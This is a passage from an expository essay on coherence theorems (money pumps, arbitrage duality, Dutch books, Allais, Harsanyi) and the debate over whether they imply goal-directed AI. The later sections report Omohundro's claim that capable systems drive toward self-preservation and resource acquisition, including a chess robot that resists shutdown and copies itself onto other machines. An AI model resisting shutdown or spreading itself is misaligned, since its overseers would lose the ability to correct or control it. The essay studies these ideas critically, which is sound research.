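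Another commenter thought that even then, keeping the mushroom was a dominated choice. If the offer of pepperoni comes, swapping would have been better, and if it doesn't, the agent ends up with anchovy, which it doesn't rank against mushroom. So swapping is sometimes better and never worse. Thornley showed that this standard leads to cycles. Go back to the accountant and the musician, and suppose that a slightly better or worse version of either job still leaves a gap between the two careers. By the commenter's standard, each of these options beats the next:

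1. The musician's job.
2. A coin toss between a slightly worse musician's job and a slightly better accountant's job.
3. The accountant's job.
4. A coin toss between a slightly worse accountant's job and a slightly better musician's job.
5. The musician's job again.

The commenter later withdrew the objection after deciding that the Caprice Rule amounts to choosing the best plan at the start and keeping to it. Following such a plan makes the agent safe from money pumps, but it again conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only what can still happen matters.

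Wentworth and Lorell's argument still works for agents that look only at the current offer. A designer, or a process like evolution, could improve such an agent's results by filling the gaps in its preferences in advance. Thornley accepts this, but points out that the agent would never notice what it was missing, so the loss wouldn't lead it to change its preferences.

Thornley also concedes that an agent has no particular reason to keep its preferential gaps. If the woman with the egg came to prefer it to the album, she would choose the egg in future, and her present preferences give her no reason to avoid that. He calls this a serious limitation for his work on AI systems, where the gaps have to last.

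## What the theorems share and where they differ

The proofs about fruit, bets, policies and incomplete preferences all separate two convex sets with a flat boundary and derive numbers from its slope. A single theorem about accepted trades underlies them and reveals an assumption that most of the results share. That assumption affects how much the results can support one another.

### Either a sure loss or a set of weights

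Write each trade an agent accepts as a list of what it gains or loses in each possible state. For example, paying 40 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains is (60, −40), with rain first. Suppose there are finitely many states and finitely many kinds of trade, and that the agent will make any of the trades in any amount, separately or together. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, prove a theorem that comes to this:

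> Exactly one of two things is true. Either some combination of the trades loses in every state, or there are nonnegative weights for the states, not all zero, under which every trade has a value of at least zero.

The value of a trade is the sum of its gains and losses across states, each multiplied by that state's weight. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

Take an agent that accepts (3, −2) and (−4, 3). If the first state has probability p, the two trades are worth

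3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 and −4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 7p.

Neither is negative as long as p is between 0.4 and 3/7, or about 0.43, so any probability in that range fits.

Now make the second trade slightly worse, so that it is (−4, 2). It is worth 2 − 6p, which means that p can be at most 1/3, but the first trade still needs p to be at least 0.4. No probability fits both, and there is a sure loss:

6 × (3, −2) + 5 × (−4, 2) = (−2, −2).

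The two possibilities cannot both hold, for the same reason that coherent prices rule out a sure loss. A separation argument shows that one of them must hold.

### Two linear programmes

You can find the weights or the losing combination by solving two linear programmes. In the first, an opponent looks for the largest guaranteed profit, z, from trading a units of (3, −2) and b units of (−4, 2). To keep the stakes finite, suppose the opponent can trade at most one unit in total. The constraints are that neither a nor b is negative and that

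3a − 4b ≤ −z, −2a + 2b ≤ −z, and a + b ≤ 1.

The best choice is a = 6/11 and b = 5/11, which guarantees a profit of 2/11.

In the second, someone who wants to make sense of the agent's trades looks for the probability that fits them least badly. For each p from 0 to 1, let v be the larger of the two trades' expected losses, or zero if neither trade has one. The aim is to make v as small as possible, subject to

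v ≥ 2 − 5p, v ≥ 6p − 2, and v ≥ 0.

The best choice is p = 4/11, which makes v equal to 2/11.

The answers match because the programmes are "dual" to each other, and dual programmes that have solutions always have the same optimum. So 2/11 is both the most an opponent can be sure of winning per unit traded and the smallest bonus that, added to both trades in both states, would let a single probability fit them. For the original pair of trades, both answers are zero. No combination of those trades guarantees the opponent a profit, and any p from 0.4 to 3/7 brings v down to zero.

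Dahl and Dahl (2012), in *Linear optimization and mathematical finance*, use this duality to look for arbitrage opportunities by computer. Nau, in a 2025 book on arbitrage, sets up similar pairs of programmes for bets, lotteries, asset prices and games, and notes that Excel's Solver tool can handle them.

### What the weights measure

The columns in these lists don't have to be states. They can be anything that the agent might have more or less of, and the meaning of the weights depends on what the columns are:

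| Columns | Trades | A losing combination | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of fruit | Swaps | Less of every fruit | Prices |
| States, with money in each | Bets | A sure loss | Probabilities |
| States, with expected losses in each | Choosing one policy over another | A policy worse than another in every state | A prior |
| Outcomes, with their chances | Preferring one lottery to another | Preferences that cancel out | Utilities |
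| People, with their utilities | Choices on behalf of a group | Everyone is worse off | Weights on persons |

When an agent picks an option, as Robert does, the "trade" is the option it picked minus one it turned down. Choosing (4, 4) over (10, 0) is then the trade (−6, 4), and choosing it over (0, 10) is (4, −6). These add up to (−2, −2), so no weights fit. But Robert made only one choice, so he hasn't lost two lives in each group. Adding half of each trade gives (−1, −1), which is what he loses by choosing (4, 4) when he could have had (5, 5). If he can't split his budget, (5, 5) isn't available, and the sum has no practical meaning. The convexity condition in the theorem about goods justifies adding his comparisons together.

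Zero weights appeared for goods, ticket prices and priors because the theorem rules out only combinations that lose in every column. With finitely many trades, positive weights on every column exist exactly when no combination loses in at least one column and gains in none. This equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many trades, as it did for the quarter-disc of lives saved and for the forecaster who always announces zero.

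### Adding preferences together

Preference cycles fit the same pattern. Write each of the pizza customer's preferences as the slice she gains minus the slice she gives up, and charge her a cent for each swap:

| Swap | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom | Cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pineapple | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pineapple for onion | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Onion for mushroom | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
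| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

If some values for the slices, and a positive value for a cent, made each swap worthwhile, the swaps together would be worth at least zero. But they add up to a loss of three cents, so the weights, which here are utilities for the pizzas, don't exist. Conversely, any set of swaps that leaves her with the slices she started with can be sorted into cycles. When there are no cycles, therefore, no set of swaps can return her to those slices, and the utilities exist.

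The preferences in the simplified Allais choices cancel in the same way, although they don't form a cycle. The columns are now the chances of each prize:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A minus 1B | −0.1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| 2B minus 2A | +0.05 | −0.5 | +0.45 |
| First row plus twice the second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If utilities fitted both preferences, the first two rows would each have a positive value, and so would the total. But the total is a row of zeros, which has a value of zero under any utilities.

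With pizza, adding up the rows just means making one swap after another, because each swap starts with the slice that the last one ended with. The Allais preferences don't link up like this, so we need a reason to add them, and independence provides it. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q and R to S:

1. By independence, it prefers an even chance of P or R to an even chance of Q or R.
2. By independence again, it prefers an even chance of Q or R to an even chance of Q or S.
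3. By transitivity, it prefers an even chance of P or R to an even chance of Q or S.

The lotteries in the last line differ by half of (P − Q) + (R − S), so comparing them adds the two preferences. Someone who rejects independence can accept both Allais preferences and deny that anything follows from their sum.

Theorems about bets need a similar assumption. Nau and McCardle assume that an agent who would accept each of two bets separately would also accept both together. De Finetti called the additivity of prices "the foundation of the whole treatment".

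### Nau's unification

Nau's book treats theorems from most of decision theory as "relatively minor variations" on the principle that agents should avoid arbitrage. For instance, he regards the theory of betting and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as mirror images. The two theories apply the same axioms to different objects. In the theory of betting, we know the amounts of money and work out the agent's probabilities, while in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, we know the probabilities and work out how much the agent values the outcomes.

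The principle also extends to groups. Suppose one agent accepts only (3, −2) and another accepts only (−4, 2). Each is coherent, because a probability of ½ fits the first and a probability of ¼ fits the second. But a trader who makes six trades with the first agent and five with the second is certain to win 2. Nau and McCardle show that a market is free of arbitrage only if some probability fits everyone's trades at once. The two agents could instead have traded with each other and shared the 2. This is why Nau, in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, describes Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, as a form of no-arbitrage.

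Nau and McCardle derive prices for ordinary goods from the absence of arbitrage. If one neighbour will sell an apple for 30 cents and another will pay 50, a trader can buy from the first, sell to the second and keep 20 cents, and no single price of apples fits both offers. Arbitrage is impossible exactly when each good has a price such that everyone who owns some of the good values a unit at that price, and nobody else values a unit at more. People who own no apples can value them at less, since they have none to sell.

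In *Research Summary*, Nau describes a result about games that he proved with McCardle. If players reveal their values by betting, they avoid a collective sure loss exactly when the outcome of the game could occur in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals that may be related, and nobody gains by ignoring their own. Suppose a husband prefers a boxing match and his wife prefers the ballet, but both would rather go out together than separately. They can toss a coin to choose the event, and once it has landed, neither gains by going to the other event alone. The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires players to choose independently, which excludes the coin toss.

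The theorems have less in common in how they penalize irrationality. Nau accepts that irrationality has material consequences in the theory of betting but not in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in general. In *New book*, Nau (2025) also acknowledges that his approach is restrictive because it mostly concerns payments of money in finitely many states.

### Probability multiplied by marginal utility

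The weights that bets reveal may not be the agent's beliefs, as the farmer's drought tickets showed. Nau and McCardle express the point as a formula. The weight for a state s is proportional to

p(s) × u′(w(s)),

where p(s) is the agent's probability for the state, w(s) is its wealth there, and u′ is its marginal utility.

They illustrate this with a share that costs $20 now and will be worth $36 after a good year or $12 after a bad one, and a loan at 8% interest. Buying a share with borrowed money gains $14.40 in a good year and loses $9.60 in a bad one. The trade breaks even if a good year has a weight of 0.4 and a bad year 0.6.

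Suppose an investor thinks a good year has a probability of 0.5. She buys shares, which makes her richer in a good year and poorer in a bad one, so an extra dollar becomes less valuable to her in a good year. She stops buying when an extra dollar is worth two thirds as much to her in a good year as in a bad one. With the utility function Nau and McCardle use, that takes about 3.4 shares. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar now gives weights in the ratio of 0.5 × 2 to 0.5 × 3, so her weight for a good year is 0.4. An investor with the same utility function who thought a good year had a probability of 0.7 would buy about 10.4 shares and also end up with a weight of 0.4. Both investors would then make small bets on the year at the same odds.

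Nau doesn't think this is a problem, because the product is all we need to describe how people trade. That seems right if we only want to predict small bets. But we can't use the weights to find out whether an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability, because the weights would obey those laws even if the beliefs didn't.

### The results compared

In the table below, the converse is the claim that anything with the derived property avoids the pattern or, if there is no pattern to avoid, satisfies the assumptions.

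| Result | Pattern avoided | Main assumptions | What follows | Does the converse hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite rankings | A cycle of preferences | Finitely many options | A score for each option | Yes |
| Trades in goods | Less of every good than was available | Attainable results form a convex set | A weight for each good | Yes |
| De Finetti's theorem | A sure loss | The same price for buying and selling; bets accepted together | Probabilities | Yes, for finite sets of bets |
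| Accuracy | Credences less accurate than others in every circumstance | A continuous, strictly proper score | Probabilities | Yes |
| Cox's theorem | None | One number for each plausibility; enough chains of propositions | Probabilities, after rescaling | Yes, if the scale is smooth enough |
| Wald's theorem, finite case | A dominated policy | Numerical losses; known chances of observations; random choice | A prior | If every state has positive probability |
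| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | None | Completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity | Utilities | Yes |
| Money pumps for independence | Paying for what one could have kept | Complete, transitive preferences; only what can still happen matters | Independence | Yes, with finitely many offers and observations |
| Savage's theorem | None | Seven axioms, applied to every act | Probabilities and utilities | Yes, but a better act may only tie |
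| Harsanyi's theorem | Overriding a unanimous preference | The observer and everyone else maximise expected utility, with shared probabilities | A positive weight for each person | Yes |
| Incomplete preferences | None | Transitivity, independence, continuity | A set of utility functions | Yes |

No single row derives a full set of probabilities and utilities from a penalty. Deriving all of expected utility from the avoidance of loss requires combining several rows and accepting the assumptions of each.

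### Do many theorems make a stronger case?

Yudkowsky thinks the number of theorems is evidence for expected utility. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes them as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure" and says its rivals have nothing comparable. He also admits to knowing less than 5% of the variants.

Agreement between arguments is good evidence when they could have gone wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of four arguments has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if all four also depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 20%, no matter how many more arguments that rely on it are added.

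Most of the theorems assume that you can add up separate gains and losses and judge the total by its parts. The theorems about bets assume that an agent will accept a package if it would accept everything in it. Those about policies assume that the agent judges a random choice by its average loss. Those about lotteries assume independence, and Harsanyi's theorem applies that condition to the social observer. Someone who thinks, like Diamond or Buchak, that the value of a gamble can depend on how its branches fit together has a reason to reject several of these assumptions at once. If Nau is right that the theorems are variations on one principle, it isn't surprising that they agree.

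However, the assumption is more doubtful in some theorems than in others. Few people would object to adding up two small bets on coins, but many object to adding up the utilities of different people. So rejecting Harsanyi's theorem isn't enough to dismiss the betting theorem, and the betting theorem gives Harsanyi's little support.

Some results depend less on independence. Cox's theorem instead requires that different routes to a conclusion agree, but it has nothing to do with utility. Gustafsson's money pumps are better evidence for expected utility, because he uses them to argue for independence instead of assuming it. His argument relies on the claim that only what can still happen matters. Resolute choosers deny this, but it is a different claim from independence. One good argument of this kind should count for more than several more representation theorems that assume independence.

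It is also unclear which theory the theorems jointly support. The agent that accepts (3, −2) and (−4, 3) avoids a sure loss, and a range of probabilities fits its trades. Narrowing the range to a single probability requires completeness, an assumption Nau and McCardle reject. Without completeness, the theorems about bets, lotteries and prices all give sets of weights. So much the same family of theorems, with weaker assumptions, supports a rival of expected utility, the theory of imprecise probabilities and utilities.

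The size of the trades matters too. An agent might accept (3, −2) in dollars but refuse (30,000, −20,000). The economist Menahem Yaari argued in 1985 that agents must be risk-neutral to avoid Dutch books. Nau and McCardle reply that this is true only if preferences add up for gambles of every size. Smooth preferences add up approximately when the gambles are small, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The agent's weights can then change as its wealth changes.

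Nau's book also drops independence. An agent can then be warier of Ellsberg's urn than of a fair coin, although its small bets at any given level of wealth still fit some set of probabilities. Showing that this agent defeats itself requires a money pump like Elga and Gustafsson's, which relies on an extra assumption about learning.

Together, the theorems support consistency at the margin. An agent that wastes nothing has to make small trades at rates that fit together, whether it is trading fruit or money in different states of the world. *On expected utility, part 4* (Carlsmith 2022) gives a general argument for this kind of consistency, both across goods and across possible worlds. The conclusion is substantial, and it is more credible because it holds in a variety of settings. But consistency at the margin doesn't establish that one probability distribution and one utility function should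 govern choices of every size.

### The theorem Wentworth is looking for

Like Yudkowsky, Wentworth thinks the case for expected utility rests on the variety of theorems and not on any one of them. But he takes the theorems' agreement as a clue to something more fundamental, and believes nobody has yet found the right theorem.

One reason is his example of an efficient market that no single utility function describes. This is compatible with Nau and McCardle's treatment of a market without arbitrage as one "representative agent", because their agent is just a set of weights that fits everyone's trades at one moment. The weights may change after the next round of trading, so they need not give a single utility function that holds at every moment. Wentworth therefore expects the right theorem to describe a market of expected utility maximisers instead of a single one.

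The either-or theorem applies only to trades that an agent would accept on the same information. If the agent receives information that nobody else can see, an observer may not know which trades those are. Suppose a bookmaker buys a ticket for 60 cents, hears some private news, and sells it for 40. Together, the two trades lose him 20 cents in every state, although each may have been sensible when he made it.

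Finally, Wentworth thinks a better theorem would derive what counts as a resource. The known theorems start with resources, such as apples, money or accuracy, and assume that the agent wants more of them. He suggests starting with an agent that makes decisions in several areas that barely affect one another. For example, someone who runs a bakery and is planning a wedding might find that the two are connected only through her money and free time. Wasting either in the bakery would leave her fewer options for the wedding, whatever kind of wedding she wanted. Money and time would then count as resources because they connect her decisions, without a separate assumption that she values them. Wentworth presents this sketch as a guess about where to look.

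## What the theorems say about actual agents

Wentworth's sketch comes from a review in which he also defended the theorems against the objection that coherence alone rules out no behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had raised this objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If he is right, learning that an agent is coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

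### Any behaviour maximises something

Let h be a complete history of the world so far, and suppose we know which action an agent would take after every possible history. Shah defines a utility function for it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step and would earn less by behaving in any other way, so it maximises this function whatever it does.

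Take a pizza customer who goes round the cycle from mushroom to pineapple to onion for ever, paying a cent for each swap. Here is how the function scores her first six offers:

| What she does | Money | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all six swaps | −6¢ | 6 |
| Accepts five and refuses the last | −5¢ | 5 |
| Refuses all six | 0¢ | 0 |

After going around the cycle twice, she has the slice she started with and six cents less. But this function assigns value only to her doing what she in fact does, not to slices or cents. Under it, she values going around the cycle, so the seller who collects her money is not running a money pump.

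Shah gives other examples, including a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise the expected value of some utility function, and it's hard to see how anyone could exploit them. They could even be intelligent, in that they could predict the future very accurately but not use the predictions to choose what to do. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but that is a fact about people, and no coherence theorem implies it.

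The customer doesn't violate transitivity because complete histories never repeat. When the seller offers her the onion a second time, she has already gone through the cycle of trades once, so she isn't choosing between the same two outcomes as before. Outcomes would repeat if we described them as snapshots of the world at a single moment, but Shah objects that snapshots leave out things an agent might care about. For instance, a list of who owns what doesn't show which owners stole their property.

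Even snapshots don't settle the matter, because going round is a failure only if she would rather have kept the money.

### Fixing a resource

Wentworth replies that the theorems assume a preference like this, and derive the agent's other preferences from how much of a resource, such as money, it will spend to get from one situation to another. An agent that could have reached the same situation with more of the resource left, whatever the world was like, isn't maximising expected utility in the sense that matters. The agent needn't value the resource for its own sake. Robert, for example, wants money only to save lives.

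One of Wentworth's examples is a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has limited energy, so we can ask whether the ways it spends energy are consistent with one another. The claim that they are isn't empty, because it could turn out to be false, and we would then have learned something about bacteria or about evolution.

Shah accepted this but pointed out that it adds two substantial assumptions, that the agent doesn't care how it uses the resource and that it does care about other things the resource can affect. The pizza customer might value money purely as a means and still spend it on laps if she likes laps. Her spending is wasteful only if she is trying to buy pizza.

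By the end of the exchange, Shah and Wentworth disagreed about very little. Shah said that for a particular system it is often obvious what counts as a scarce resource, and that the theorems then have real content. Wentworth agreed that the theorems don't show that every useful machine must be an expected utility maximiser. Shah was objecting to a more abstract argument, in which someone infers that an AI is dangerous just from its intelligence, without specifying a system or a resource. Wentworth thought this a fair answer, though he worried that many readers had come away thinking the theorems are much harder to apply than they are.

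A later commenter objected that training would remove a preference for going in circles. If a training process grades an AI system on its results, it will penalize strategies that waste effort and end up where they began. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds the premise Shah said was missing, namely that the system cares about outcomes, because people trained it on outcomes. That seems right, and it means that evidence for the premise has to come from how people train AI systems.

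### From coherence to goals

The abstract argument goes back to Omohundro. In a talk posted by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he claimed that every self-improving system becomes a rational economic agent, whether it starts out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover, because improving itself means removing the weaknesses that expose it to loss. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) adds that these systems will have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines, unless its designers took special care.

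Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser would defeat itself in some possible situation.
2. A highly capable system won't defeat itself.
3. So it will act like an expected utility maximiser.
4. So it will pursue goals, and will want resources and its own survival as means to them.

Thornley rejects the first step, since an agent can leave options unranked and still avoid dominated choices. Shah objects to the fourth step because the twitching robot acts like an expected utility maximiser but has no use for extra resources.

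Omohundro's chess robot is different because its goal is to win, and more computing power would help. But Shah points out that Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish in the world. So the robot has goals from the start, and coherence only makes it pursue them more consistently.

The same gap affects a common worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong but the only resulting harm is a stubbed toe. The frightening mistakes are about something much broader, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah thinks that functions of that sort do lead to goal-directed behaviour, as would most functions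 simple enough for a system to represent explicitly. This is a reason to worry about some utility maximisers, but not all.

### Coherent as far as we can tell

The second step is also too strong as it stands, because no physical system can be perfectly coherent. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which sets out Yudkowsky's view, explains why with a mathematical example. An agent might give some statement a 30% chance of being a theorem. When asked how likely it is that both the statement and a certain lemma are true, it might say 60%, if the lemma suggests a way to prove the statement. These answers are inconsistent, since two claims can't be more probable together than one of them is alone, and the agent received no new outside evidence between them. To avoid every such inconsistency, it would have to work out all the consequences of its beliefs before answering.

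So Yudkowsky makes the weaker claim that people won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence by a sufficiently optimised agent. If we can spot the problem in advance, a more capable system can easily find it too, and if the problem is serious enough for us to care about, it will be worth fixing. The system or its programmers only have to notice that it has spent $150 on taxis and is back in Berkeley, which doesn't require knowing any decision theory.

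Arbital lists several ways this could fail. Some inconsistencies may do so little damage that fixing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power. There may be a better alternative to expected utility that nobody has thought of yet. People might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. For reasons like these, the entry advises against any safety plan that fails catastrophically if an advanced AI turns out not to be coherent.

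The remaining step goes from "we can't predict any violations" to "we should reason as if there won't be any". Yudkowsky doesn't know of a relevant case where this step fails, but it is safer for some purposes than others. An amateur who can't guess a chess champion's next mistake should expect a good move, but shouldn't bet that the champion will play a thousand games without a mistake. Similarly, assuming coherence may be the best way to predict what an AI will do next and still be unsafe as an assumption about everything it will ever do.

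### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks that Shah's argument proves less than people suppose, because coherence may be logically compatible with any behaviour and still make some behaviour much more likely. Grace also distinguishes being coherent from looking coherent. An agent whose own preferences conflict has an incentive to change, even though an observer can always invent a utility function that fits what it does.

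She imagines an assistant program that makes three decisions for its user:

| Decision | Weekly price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a gym membership | $5 | Standard membership |
| Upgrades it | $7 | Morning classes as well |
| Takes an off-peak discount | $6 | Evenings only |

The user now pays a dollar more than at the start for a membership that seems worse. If the program's goal is for the user to have money and a good membership, and it weighs these differently from one decision to the next, it is wasting something it values. But the program may instead value accepting gym salesmen's offers for its own sake, in which case its choices need not be wasteful.

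Pressure to fix this can come from the program itself, its makers, or more coherent competitors. Grace expects the result to look like a less conflicted version of the original. In another of her examples, an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a passion for one exact sequence of purchases, or for something unrelated such as riding dolphins. Settling on a price also reduces waste, so the agent pursues what it wants more effectively. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

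This depends on what "indifferent" means for the agent with the balls. If it treats every price in the range as an exact tie, anyone can take five blue balls from it by selling it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buying the red ball back for ten. If the range is a preferential gap, the agent can follow Thornley's rule and refuse the second trade. It then avoids the loss that would give it a reason to settle on one price.

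Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although she adds that engineers may be able to build agents without such inconsistencies in a few years.

In the discussion under her essay, Grace and Shah found that they had been talking about different steps. Grace was explaining how an agent with weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, might come to pursue them consistently. Shah thought that made sense, though, like her, he didn't know how strong the effect would be. But he denied that intelligence alone guarantees even weak goals. He doubted, for instance, that one could accurately describe the language model GPT-3 as caring about anything.

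The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the more basic objection that we don't know what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. If we define the agent's preferences by its behaviour, Shah's construction fits any behaviour. Defining them by what goes on inside the agent requires an account of those internal features, which Ngo didn't think Grace or anybody else had given. He compared utility to the "health points" that characters in computer games lose when injured. Health points are loosely related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon can't use them to design an artificial liver.

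Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a health-point theory would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could help with triage, but not with questions about a particular organ, such as the liver. On that view, utilities may be useful for predicting an AI system's choices even if they are a poor guide to building one.

### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

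Grace has also raised a puzzle about the pressure itself. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. She is willing to pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But she judged each swap to be fair, so by her own standards $1 is worth as much as $2. Repeating the swaps makes any two sums of money equivalent, along with anything else she would buy with them. It is then unclear why she should see the lost dollar as a sign that something is wrong, rather than as a harmless exchange between things of equal value.

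Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. Reasoning from her inconsistent preferences, the person can conclude that she would be better off with more coherent ones, but also with less coherent ones. Yet slightly inconsistent people don't seem to value everything equally, and they seem to Grace to become more coherent over time.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote, turns this puzzle into one of four conditions. An incoherent agent will change on its own only if:

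- it can detect the inconsistency;
- the risk of a real loss is high enough to make the problem a priority;
- it treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and doesn't infer that losing money must be fine;
- it is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition is much less of an obstacle when someone other than the agent corrects it. A company that loses money through its trading program knows that it wants money, so it has a reason to correct the program. But the company wants a program that serves its interests, and as AI Impacts observes, it isn't clear that coherence adds any further motive.

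### When consistency isn't worth the price

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that even a very capable system might do well to remain exploitable. Company boards face intense competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Here is one way that could happen with three directors:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
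| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Majority votes can form a cycle: Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. Companies still vote this way, presumably because such cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

Bales thinks the benefits of coherence are smaller than they look. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods being traded. Such a person could often exploit even a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it, threatening it, or knowing more about the stock market.

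Coherence also has drawbacks. The effort an agent puts into removing inconsistencies could go into something else, such as learning about finance. Choosing as if by expected utility is computationally intractable unless the agent describes the world quite coarsely. And an AI system with cyclic preferences might not want a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original would regard as paying to make things worse.

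His points about exploiters work better against money pumps than against the waste that Wald's theorem describes, which can occur without an exploiter. His points about resources apply to both. An agent can reasonably put up with some waste if finding and removing it would use more resources than it saves.

Bales makes a more modest prediction: optimisation will push AI systems towards the behaviour of expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. We can learn little from this unless we also know what kind of utility function to expect. We might look for clues in current training methods, or argue that successful systems will tend to have fairly simple goals. But Bales suggests that once we know that much about a system's goals, this knowledge may be more useful than the expected utility model.

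### Measuring consistency

Researchers can also test actual agents. In one version of the Allais experiment, researchers gave each of the two choices to a separate, randomly picked group of people. If 70% of the first group take the safe option and 60% of the second take the risky one, at least 30% of people would presumably make both choices, though researchers can't identify them. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. This may be because people notice more differences between their options and so have more ways to be inconsistent.

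In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, which a utility function fitted better. This is some evidence for the trend that Omohundro and Grace would expect. But the models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so their answers can't show whether they had a preferential gap between them, and the test provides little evidence about completeness. The models also gave up nothing by answering. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would stick to the same rates of exchange while spending a limited budget on a long task, which is closer to what the theorems are about.
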